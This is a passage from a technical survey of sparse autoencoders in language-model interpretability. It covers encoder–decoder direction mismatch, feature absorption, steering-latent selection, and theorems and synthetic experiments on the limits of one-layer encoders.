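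With more atoms than dimensions, usually no direction is perpendicular to all the other atoms, and the encoder has to compromise. The best linear readout minimizes the average of $(w^{\top}x - z_j)^2$. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and subtract all averages first, which a bias can do. Ordinary least squares then requires $Cw$ to equal the covariance of $x$ with $z_j$. If the coefficients are uncorrelated with one another and with any noise, that covariance is $\sigma_j^2 d_j$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of $z_j$, and so

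$$w_j = \sigma_j^2\, C^{-1} d_j .$$

$C$ measures how much the activations vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with high variance, where other features cause most of the variation, and more weight to directions with low variance, where feature $j$ stands out. For the two atoms above, the formula gives $(1, -0.75)$ whatever the two variances are. Noise moves the encoder direction closer to the decoder direction, because turning away from $d_2$ also amplifies noise. If both coefficients have the same variance and each entry of $x$ has independent noise with that variance, the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

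An encoder can be inaccurate even when its directions have a high cosine with the decoder's. For the three atoms at 120 degrees in the first section, if all three are equally active, $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The best linear readout of each coefficient is then the atom itself, up to scale, and the cosine is 1. But the encoder misses $d_1$ in $0.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2$, because no single ReLU neuron can compute that coefficient.

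### Feature absorption

A difference between the two directions can also mean that the dictionary has merged features that the model represents separately. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed how this happens when one feature occurs only together with another. Every occurrence of the word "short", for example, is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Call the general feature the parent, $f_1$, and the specific one the child, $f_2$, and let their directions be orthogonal with length 1. The activation vector then contains $f_1$ alone, $f_1 + f_2$, or neither. Two SAEs can reconstruct all of these perfectly:

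| SAE | Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on $f_1$ | Activation on $f_1 + f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Parent | $f_1$ | $f_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Faithful | Child | $f_2$ | $f_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Parent | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | Child | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 | 1 |

In the absorbed version, the child latent contributes both features and the parent latent stays inactive on $f_1 + f_2$. This uses one fewer active latent without increasing reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

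Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move toward the absorbed version gradually. They let the parent's encoder be $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the child's decoder be $f_2 + \delta f_1$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. On $f_1 + f_2$ the two latents have activations $1 - \delta$ and 1, and reconstruction remains perfect for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average L1 penalty is proportional to

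$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} ,$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. The proof lets the child's atom grow longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid. Holding its length at 1 does not change the conclusion, because the child's activation on $f_1 + f_2$ is then $\sqrt2$ under full absorption, and the faithful version still needs a total of 2.

The absorbed SAE's encoder is correct for its dictionary, whose atoms are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. The encoder directions in the table are $f_1 - f_2$, which measures the first atom's coefficient without interference from the second, and $f_2$, which does the reverse. The cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions is 0.71, close to the 0.8 in the two-atom example, where the difference is harmless. The cosine therefore cannot be used to distinguish absorption from a useful correction.

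*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found that latents that closely resembled another latent tended to have less similar encoder and decoder directions. The paper attributes this to avoiding interference, but absorption could again be the cause. An absorbed parent and child also have similar decoder directions (here with a cosine of 0.71) and would produce the same correlation.

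To test whether absorption occurs in practice, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data containing four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

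Less regular data produced partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired weakly alongside the child's to correct the total. The parent latent's activation was 0.22 with both features at strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present and 1.00 when the parent was alone. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents and has no L1 penalty, since a latent not needed for one feature can be used for another.

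### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

For language models, Chanin and colleagues chose first letters as the features to study because they could check them on any word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end with a word whose letter the model must supply. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activation vectors of those words as a reference. For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

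No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. The letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 fired on more of the correct words but also on wrong ones.

In one SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

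An intervention confirmed that the model uses this component. Removing latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, while removing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect of removing latent 1085 was no longer significant after the researchers took the probe direction out of its decoder vector.

To measure how common this is, they first allowed for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general feature among several specific latents. One SAE, for example, has separate latents for words starting with lowercase and uppercase L. They counted a case of absorption when

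1. the probe recognized the letter but all of its latents were inactive,
2. another latent had the largest effect on the model's answer, ahead of the next by at least 1.0, and
3. that latent's cosine with the probe was above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly classified as having the letter. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied widely between letters, and followed no clear pattern across layers. SAEs that the team trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also showed absorption. Changing L0 does not solve the problem, because the settings that reduce absorption also make the letter latents fire on more words without the letter.

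Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are probably underestimates. The measure misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and changes at the original word have little effect.

### Why a better solver does not help

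Suppose the absorbed dictionary has two atoms of length 1, the parent $f_1$ and the child $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$. The only exact code for the input $f_1 + f_2$ is 0 for the parent and $\sqrt2$ for the child. Matching pursuit finds this code in one round, because the child's inner product with the input is $\sqrt2$ and the parent's is 1. An L1 solver also leaves the parent at 0, and it lowers the child's coefficient by $\lambda$. Per-input inference with this dictionary therefore leaves the parent latent inactive, as the encoder does.

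Learning the dictionary with an exact solver does not remove the incentive for absorption either. On inputs that contain both features, the faithful dictionary uses two active atoms with a total activation of 2, while the absorbed one uses one atom with an activation of 1.41. Adding the combination of $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the faithful dictionary would give the same result, because the solver would use the combination. Absorption therefore comes from the sparsity objective. Training with a solver could still make it more or less frequent in practice, and researchers tested this in 2026.

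Restricting the encoder can prevent absorption. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same line of experiments, reports that tying the encoder and decoder weights eliminated absorption in toy models. With tied weights, the parent latent has to read along $f_1$, so it fires on $f_1 + f_2$ even if the child's atom already includes $f_1$. The reconstruction would then contain $f_1$ twice, which makes the absorbed dictionary a poor choice.

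But tied weights bring back crosstalk. If the two overlapping atoms from earlier are the true features, no choice of biases lets a tied ReLU encoder reconstruct both $d_1$ alone and $d_2$ alone. In the discussion under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, one participant argued that a difference between encoder and decoder directions shouldn't be treated as evidence for untying them, because absorption also produces one. Another suggested keeping the weights untied but mildly penalizing dissimilarity. Researchers had already disagreed about this in 2023, when the discussion of *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* included the worry that untied weights might encourage an SAE to exploit nonlinearity.

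### Reading the two directions of a latent

Bricken and colleagues wanted the description of which inputs activate each latent to agree with the description of its effects on later computation. The encoder direction and bias, together with any competition between latents (as in TopK), determine which inputs activate a latent. The decoder direction determines what later layers receive from the latent when it is active.

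The usual tests examine the encoder and decoder directions separately. Lists of top activating examples test the encoder direction. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations, often on inputs where the encoder would not activate the latent. Ablation, which sets a latent to zero, subtracts its decoder direction in proportion to its activation. Liu and Deng point out that ablation therefore cannot confirm a claim about what activates the latent. If a latent for "short" has absorbed the feature "starts with S", its top examples show only the word "short", but steering with it also adds some of the "starts with S" direction.

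An absorbed parent latent can pass both kinds of test. The top examples for latent 6510 would be words that start with S, and its decoder direction is closely aligned with the S probe. It fails by not firing on some words that start with S, and those words never appear in a list of its activating examples. Finding them requires labelled inputs that contain the feature.

It follows that an inactive latent does not show that its feature is absent. A safer check adds up what all active latents contribute along a probe direction $p$ for the feature:

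$$\sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\top} p .$$

For "short", the main S latent contributes nothing to this sum and latent 1085 contributes most of what is needed. To detect absorption in later layers, Chanin and colleagues propose a similar calculation that compares each latent's share with the projection of the original activation vector. The check needs a good probe, so it loses part of the advantage of an unsupervised method. This matters most if a latent is meant to monitor something such as deception, where missing a case could have serious consequences.

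### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Choosing a latent from its top examples turns out to be a poor way to find one that steers well. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent they applied the logit lens, which multiplies the decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. They then computed two scores:

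- The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear among those 20.
- The output score measures how much steering with the latent raises the rank and probability of the best-placed of the 20 after a neutral prompt.

Few latents had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and fell to nearly zero in the last third, where output scores were high. In the middle, both were low.

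A latent for the word "primary" in layer 8 of one model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it made the model write coherently about hair. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens in the generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random had no significant effect.

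Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the intended concept, fluency and adherence to instructions. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their results with scores published earlier by the benchmark's creators. Their own unfiltered run was already better than those scores:

| Steering method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
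| SAE, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as published with AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In their own runs, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also excludes concepts whose latents failed the filter, so it does not show that SAEs can steer toward any given concept equally well.

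These results do not measure how far encoder and decoder directions differ, because both scores use the decoder's promoted tokens. The "primary" latent would probably behave the same way with tied weights. Its decoder direction appears to represent the current word as "primary" to later layers, which then predict "school", as they would after the word itself. A latent can therefore detect one thing and promote another simply because many layers separate it from the output.

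Liu and Deng compared each encoder direction with the model's input embeddings and each decoder direction with its output matrix. They counted a latent as semantic if the best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, encoder directions often passed this test in the first layers but almost never after the first third of the network. Decoder directions almost never passed at the start, but more than half did at the final layer. In the two Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, both directions gave similar results, with high pass rates near the start and end of the network and lower ones in the middle.

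Ablation also supported the decoder results. Removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of similar length that were active at the same position.

The model may use a latent that promotes no recognizable token, so a low output score is weak evidence that a latent is unused. Liu and Deng used the decoder directions to predict which latents would affect the next layer's attention. In the median pair, removing a latent predicted to direct attention from its own position changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent.

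Choosing latents for steering by how closely their activations track the desired behaviour has the same weakness as choosing them by top examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found this ranking suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer comparably well. The paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection, since feature splitting may have spread the behaviour over several latents.

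## What a one-layer encoder can and cannot recover: theorems from 2015 to 2026

A one-layer encoder can reduce interference by turning its directions away from overlapping atoms. But each direction is the same for every input, while the interference changes with the set of active atoms. Results from 2015 to 2019 show that a linear map followed by a threshold finds the right atoms, and results from 2024 onward show that no such encoder recovers every sparse code. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the codes and require different degrees of accuracy.

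### When a single threshold is enough

Suppose the atoms have length 1 and coherence $\mu$, and $x$ is an exact sum of $k$ atoms whose coefficients lie between $z_{\min} > 0$ and $z_{\max}$. A tied encoder takes the inner product of $x$ with every atom. For an active atom $d_i$, the result is its own coefficient plus interference from the other $k-1$ active atoms, each of which contributes at most $\mu z_{\max}$ in either direction. For an inactive atom $d_j$, the result is interference from all $k$. Therefore

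$$d_i^{\top}x \ \ge\ z_{\min} - \mu(k-1)\,z_{\max}, \qquad d_j^{\top}x \ \le\ \mu k\, z_{\max} .$$

A threshold between these two bounds activates exactly the right latents. There is room for one if

$$z_{\min} > \mu(2k-1)\, z_{\max} .$$

The coefficients can still be wrong by up to $\mu(k-1)z_{\max}$, but a least-squares fit to the chosen atoms would correct them.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all its coefficients after each pick, has a weaker requirement. In the first round, the atom with the largest coefficient has an inner product of at least $z_{\max} - \mu(k-1)z_{\max}$, while no inactive atom exceeds $\mu k z_{\max}$. The algorithm therefore picks an active atom if $\mu(2k-1) < 1$, which is the same as

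$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big) .$$

Exact recovery no longer depends on the size of the smallest coefficient. After the refit, the residual is still a combination of the same $k$ atoms, so the same argument applies, with absolute values in place of signed ones. The residual is perpendicular to every atom already chosen, so each round adds a new one. After at most $k$ rounds, the code is exact.

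Basis pursuit has the same guarantee. It chooses the code with the smallest L1 norm among all codes that reproduce $x$ exactly. If $h$ is the difference between two such codes, then $Dh = 0$, and taking the inner product with $d_i$ gives $|h_i| \le \mu \sum_{j \ne i} |h_j|$. Adding $\mu |h_i|$ to both sides and rearranging gives $|h_i| \le \frac{\mu}{1+\mu} \|h\|_1$. Under the condition above, any $k$ entries of $h$ therefore account for less than half of $\|h\|_1$, so changing the true code to any other adds more to the L1 norm outside the support than it can remove inside.

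With equal coefficients, the condition for thresholding also becomes $\mu(2k-1) < 1$. So in the worst case, the solvers have an advantage only when the coefficients differ in magnitude. Interference from strong atoms can then exceed the signal of a weak one, and orthogonal matching pursuit subtracts the strong atoms' contributions before selecting the weak atom.

When $\mu = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, thresholding needs the smallest coefficient to be more than half the largest. If the coefficients are 1, 1 and 0.4, the weak atom's inner product can be as low as 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while an absent atom's can reach 0.24, so no threshold separates them. The two solvers can handle up to five active atoms with any coefficients, because the bound is 5.5. With five active atoms, thresholding would need every coefficient to be above 90% of the largest.

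These guarantees cover few codes of the kind found in language models. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small has 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. A dictionary of that shape has a coherence of at least about 0.035, so the guarantees can cover at most 14 active atoms, and this SAE used about 36. Randomly placed atoms would have a coherence of about 0.2, which lowers the limit to two. But a code outside the guarantees may still be recoverable, since the bound assumes that every interference term is as large as possible and that the terms add up in the least favourable way.

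An untied encoder can do better than the coherence suggests. If each encoder direction $w_i$ has an inner product of 1 with its own atom, the derivation for thresholding still holds with $\mu$ replaced by the largest $|w_i^{\top}d_j|$ for $i \neq j$. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example in which all the atoms point in nearly the same direction and each encoder direction is almost perpendicular to its own atom, yet every feature is still readable. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one long vector to all the atoms and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the encoder directions. The long vectors contribute almost nothing to the inner products. So neither the overlap between atoms nor the cosine between a latent's two directions determines whether a one-layer encoder can work.

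### Guarantees for random codes

Assuming random codes allows stronger guarantees, because interference terms then tend to cancel. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) analysed dictionary learning that computes its codes with one threshold step. They assume incoherent atoms, random codes whose non-zero coefficients have a minimum size, and a starting dictionary close to the true one. Under these assumptions, the threshold step finds the right support with high probability, and alternating it with dictionary updates reduces the dictionary's error by a constant factor per round until only a small error remains.

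In *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2018), Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that an autoencoder's single ReLU layer can recover the support of the codes. They also prove that the expected gradient of the squared error becomes negligible near the true dictionary as the code grows longer. This is necessary for training to settle there but does not guarantee that it will. In *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), Nguyen, Wong and Hegde prove that gradient descent recovers the dictionary for autoencoders with tied weights and sparse codes with signed or non-negative coefficients, if the initialization and settings are suitable.

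O'Neill and colleagues describe the 2018 and 2019 work as local and probabilistic. It assumes that the weights start near the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular distribution, and it concludes that the encoder gets most codes right. The true dictionary for a language model is unknown, so nobody initializes an SAE near it, and the convergence results don't carry over directly. The support-recovery results are more relevant because they show that a one-layer encoder can be good enough once the dictionary is right.

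### Why no one-layer encoder is exact

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues concerns every code, not just most codes. If at most $K \ge 2$ of $N$ sources are active at once, and a linear projection maps them into $M < N$ dimensions, then an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortization gap. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign and requires the encoder to recover only their absolute values. A ReLU encoder trivially fails this test because $x$ and $-x$, which have the same absolute coefficients, produce opposite inputs to the ReLU, so the informative case is non-negative coefficients.

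The proof compares what the encoder does to single atoms with what it does to pairs. A latent's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinearity, and we ignore biases for now.

1. Feed the encoder each atom by itself, with coefficient 1. The pre-activations form the $N \times N$ matrix $WD$. Its rank is at most $M$, because every input has only $M$ dimensions.
2. For the code to be right, latent $i$ must have a pre-activation of exactly 1 on its own atom and at most 0 on every other.
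3. Now feed it the sum $d_i + d_j$. Pre-activations add, so latent $i$ has the value $1 + (WD)_{ij}$. The correct output is still 1, and therefore $(WD)_{ij} = 0$.
4. Since any two atoms may occur together, all off-diagonal entries of $WD$ are zero. The matrix is then the identity, which has rank $N$, and that is impossible because $N > M$.

A bias does not help, because it adds the same amount in steps 2 and 3. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which leave the values they keep unchanged. Stacking layers or repeating the step avoids the problem, as the paper acknowledges, because the output is then no longer a thresholded linear function of $x$.

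The theorem also assumes that $K\log(N/K) \le M$ and that the projection satisfies the restricted isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of sparse vectors. The proof uses neither assumption. They ensure that a better algorithm could find the code, so that the failure can be attributed to the encoder.

As written, the first of these conditions does not ensure this. Compressed sensing requires a constant times $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions, and the theorem leaves out the constant. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that its exact value is not known in general. For three sources with two active, $2\ln(3/2)$ is 0.81, so the condition would allow a single dimension, but one number cannot determine two unknown coefficients.

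Telling all signed codes with $K$ active atoms apart also requires at least $2K$ dimensions (or $N$, if there are fewer than $2K$ atoms), regardless of any constant. Two such codes can differ in $2K$ places, so every set of $2K$ atoms must be linearly independent. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain, the restricted isometry property guarantees this if it holds for vectors with $2K$ non-zero entries, but the theorem does not specify how many non-zero entries the property must cover. The synthetic data of O'Neill and colleagues, with 16 sources, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions, meet the limit of 6. Their illustration of the theorem has three sources, two of them active, in only two dimensions, which is below the limit of 3. Signed codes are not unique in that illustration, so failing to recover them would not show a weakness in the encoder. Non-negative codes can be unique, as they are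 for three atoms at 120 degrees, and for those atoms there is a more direct proof.

### A proof for three atoms in a plane

Put the atoms at $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $d_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, with non-negative coefficients and at most two active. If $x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2$, its coordinates are $x_1 = z_1 - z_2/2$ and $x_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} z_2$, so $z_1 = x_1 + x_2/\sqrt3$. If $d_3$ is active in place of $d_2$, the sign of $x_2$ flips. If only $d_2$ and $d_3$ are active, $x_1 + |x_2|/\sqrt3$ equals minus the smaller of their coefficients, which is never positive. One formula therefore covers every case:

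$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_1 + \frac{|x_2|}{\sqrt3}\Big) .$$

For the usual example, $0.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2$, the coordinates are −0.1 and 0.866, and the formula gives −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4.

The earlier argument against a single ReLU neuron extends to every other function of one projection. Suppose a latent computes this coefficient as $f(w^{\top}x + b)$, where $f$ may be any function. The projection $w^{\top}x$ is zero along the line through the origin perpendicular to $w$, so the latent has the same output everywhere on that line. At the origin nothing is active. To be correct there, the latent must output 0, and so it outputs 0 along the whole line. But the true coefficient is zero only within the 120-degree sector between $d_2$ and $d_3$. The line extends in two opposite directions from the origin, and at least one of them lies outside this sector, where $d_1$ is active, so the latent is wrong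 there for any choice of $w$, $b$ and $f$.

This proof rules out detecting whether $d_1$ is present, as well as recovering exact coefficients. A latent meant only to indicate the presence of $d_1$ would have the same output at the origin and at a point where $d_1$ is active.

A hidden layer that supplies $|x_2|$ and passes on $x_1$ solves the problem, much as the earlier two-neuron formula did. A tied TopK encoder with $k = 2$ that ranks by signed value picks the right pair whenever two atoms are active, because the absent atom's inner product with $x$ is lower than each active atom's by 1.5 times that active atom's coefficient. But in the example, it still gives $d_1$ a coefficient of −0.1 instead of 0.4. Comparing latents can therefore identify the support even when no latent could detect its own feature alone, and refitting the two coefficients would then make the code exact.

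The impossibility also depends on all three pairs occurring. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_3$ never occur together. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_1 + \frac{x_2}{\sqrt3}\Big)$$

gives the first coefficient exactly for every input that does occur, and it uses a single projection. If $d_1$ and $d_3$ later do occur together, the same latent returns $z_1 - z_3$, or zero if that is negative. Nothing in the earlier data would have revealed the fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs in this way by withholding certain combinations of features from training. In their plot of a case with three concepts, two dimensions and two active, the SAE does not recover the codes, while sparse coding recovers them up to scale.

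### Noise and exact probabilities

Real activations are not exact sums of a few atoms. With noise, even an ideal method can only calculate the probability that each feature is present. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that a one-layer encoder cannot always calculate this probability, and they use the result to argue for their encoder-free method, BeFOND. Their model assumes that each feature is either present with coefficient 1 or absent, independently of the others, and that every dimension has Gaussian noise of variance 1. If an atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of one projection, $f(w^{\top}x + b)$, gives the correct probability for every $x$ that the atom's feature is present.

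The proof rests on the direction in which the log-odds of the feature, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise fastest. For a function of one projection, this direction is always $w$ or its opposite. For the true log-odds it varies, which is easy to check with two atoms. Let $q_1$ be the probability that feature 2 is present, given $x$ and given that feature 1 is present, and let $q_0$ be the same probability given that feature 1 is absent. Differentiating the log-odds of feature 1 gives

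$$\nabla_x \log\frac{p}{1-p} = d_1 - (q_0 - q_1)\,d_2 .$$

If the atoms overlap positively, $q_0$ is larger than $q_1$, which is explaining away in its original statistical sense. The difference between $q_0$ and $q_1$ is nearly zero when the input leaves no doubt about feature 2 and larger when the input is ambiguous, so the direction changes with $x$.

How far the direction turns depends on the noise. For two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6, like the pair in the previous section, it turns by at most 7 degrees if the atoms are as long as the noise's standard deviation, and by up to 56 degrees if they are three times as long. But a large turn need not cause many errors. When the atoms are ten times as long as the noise's standard deviation, an encoder with the fixed direction from the previous section, $(1, -0.75)$, and a threshold halfway between "absent" and "present" misjudges only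 about 3 inputs in 100,000, so the proposition still holds but has almost no practical consequence.

In this model the probability is also the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, so the result applies both to explicit probabilities and to latents trained to approximate coefficients. It covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, gated encoders with shared weights, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK encoders that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover ordinary TopK, because whether a latent fires there depends on all the other pre-activations. Vafaii and colleagues call their proposition a generalization of the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues. Their proposition doesn't require more atoms than dimensions, and two overlapping atoms in a plane are enough, but it doesn't cover coefficients that vary in size.

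### A million concepts in a few thousand dimensions

None of these impossibility results depends on how crowded the dictionary is. The bounds of Garg and colleagues do, growing roughly with the square of the number of active features for linear probes and in proportion to it for nonlinear decoding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers into both formulas for $N = 10^6$ concepts with $k = 100$ active at once:

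$$k\ln\frac Nk \approx 920, \qquad \frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac Nk \approx 20{,}000 .$$

They point out that 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models, is well above the first number and far below the second. On this reading, such a model could hold a million concepts that a solver can recover but a linear probe cannot.

Both numbers assume that unknown constants equal 1. In simulations of nonlinear recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery begins to succeed when the constant is near 2. That doubles the requirement to about 1,840 dimensions, which is still below 4,096.

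The linear figure is much less certain. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues assumes that the permitted error is larger than $k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt N$. For the million concepts this threshold is 2.2, but the coefficients are at most 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the example. A companion theorem on detecting binary features requires $k < \sqrt N$, which the example satisfies, but its constant is unspecified. Their upper bound has explicit constants, but its random construction would need about 2.6 million dimensions to keep errors below 0.5, and one million dimensions would already be enough to make all the atoms perpendicular. The formulas therefore establish how the requirements grow, but 20,000 is not an estimate for any actual model.

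The limit on ReLU latents comes from the companion theorem, which does not cover TopK, for the same reason as before. The theorem allows the encoder directions to differ from the atoms, so the limit applies even when the weights are untied.

### Every combination or a typical one

The quadratic growth comes from requiring the probes to work for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, drops that requirement. He draws the atoms at random, fixes one set of $k$ active features beforehand, and asks how likely it is that all the readings are accurate. Without noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true coefficient with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

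$$M \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta} .$$

The required number of dimensions now grows with $k$ rather than $k^2$, because interference terms with random signs mostly cancel. The sum of $k$ such terms is typically proportional to $\sqrt k$, compared with $k$ in the worst case. For a million concepts with 100 active, errors below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, compared with 2.6 million for the explicit worst-case construction.

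For any set of features chosen in advance, almost all random dictionaries let a one-layer encoder recover the set. Each of those dictionaries still fails on some other sets, because someone who can see the atoms can pick features whose interference adds up. In 4,096 dimensions, with 100 active features chosen in advance and all coefficients equal to 1, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the active features are instead the 100 whose atoms best match the absent one, the interference reaches about 6.

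Vompa's corollary on support recovery has the same form as the first condition in this section. A separating threshold exists if the largest reading among absent features is below the smallest among active ones. Requiring no errors among a million features is a strict standard, and allowing a few considerably reduces the number of dimensions needed. If the interference is treated as Gaussian, an approximation that Vompa checked in simulations, and the threshold is set at 0.75 in 4,096 dimensions, a one-layer encoder misses about 5 of the 100 active features and wrongly activates about one of the remaining million. So simple latents could still find nearly all the active features on a typical input in a model with far fewer than the 20,000 dimensions in the comparison by Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

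That calculation gives every feature the same strength. If the coefficients are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold that again produces about one false activation misses around 43 of the 100 active features, nearly all of them weak. Unequal magnitudes therefore make thresholding harder for typical codes too, and a solver can improve on it most for weakly active features.

A language model's features are not randomly placed and do not occur in random combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Their interference is then positive and helps a simple encoder detect both. An unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" lacks that help. Because of these correlations, a one-layer encoder can do better on ordinary text than the random model predicts, and worse on rare combinations.

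An impossibility theorem also puts no lower limit on the average gap. With the three atoms at 120 degrees, a tied ReLU encoder is exact whenever a single atom is active. Its gap on the usual two-atom example is 0.06, with at most two active atoms allowed and no penalty. If one input in a hundred is like that example and the rest contain one atom each, the average gap is 0.0006. The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues holds whether the average gap is 0.06 or 0.0006.

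The size of the gap on real activations depends on quantities the theorems don't provide, such as how strongly the atoms overlap, how unequal the coefficients are and which features occur together. Vompa trained TopK SAEs with and without refinement steps, in which the encoder uses the residual to correct its coefficients and again keeps the 32 largest. On the image model CLIP, 16 steps raised the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the explained variance was about 0.999 with or without them, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly more with 16 steps than with none. Each version learned its own dictionary, so these differences combine the effects of inference and dictionary learning. The two are easier to separate on synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known.

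## Measuring the gap on synthetic data, and the cost of closing it, 2024 to 2025

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder must get some codes wrong, but their theorem doesn't give the average error. To measure it, they generated synthetic data from known codes. In their main experiments, each input had 8 dimensions and was an exact weighted sum of 3 atoms from a dictionary of 16, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between its codes and the true codes, and the tests differed in how much information the methods were given in advance.

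### Given the codes, the dictionary, or neither

When the true codes are available for training, an encoder can learn to predict them by regression, without the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder and several MLPs to maximize the cosine similarity between predicted and true codes. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher in MCC than the one-layer encoder. Both had the same targets, so the difference shows how much more an encoder can learn with the extra layer.

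In the known-dictionary test, every method used the true atoms. The one-layer encoder and the MLPs were trained to minimize reconstruction error. Inference-time optimization (ITO) started from the one-layer encoder's codes and improved them by gradient steps on the error plus an L1 penalty. ITO scored highest. The MLPs scored nearly 10% above the one-layer encoder, with little difference between 32 and 256 hidden units.

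The experiment with unknown codes and an unknown dictionary used 1,024 inputs for training and another 1,024 for testing. The SAE and the MLPs each learned an encoder and a dictionary, ITO used the SAE's dictionary, and sparse coding optimized a dictionary and the codes together without an encoder. Over five runs of 100,000 steps, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher on codes than the SAE, ITO and the MLPs, which had similar scores, with the MLPs slightly ahead. Sparse coding and the MLPs both scored about 10% higher than the SAE on the dictionary.

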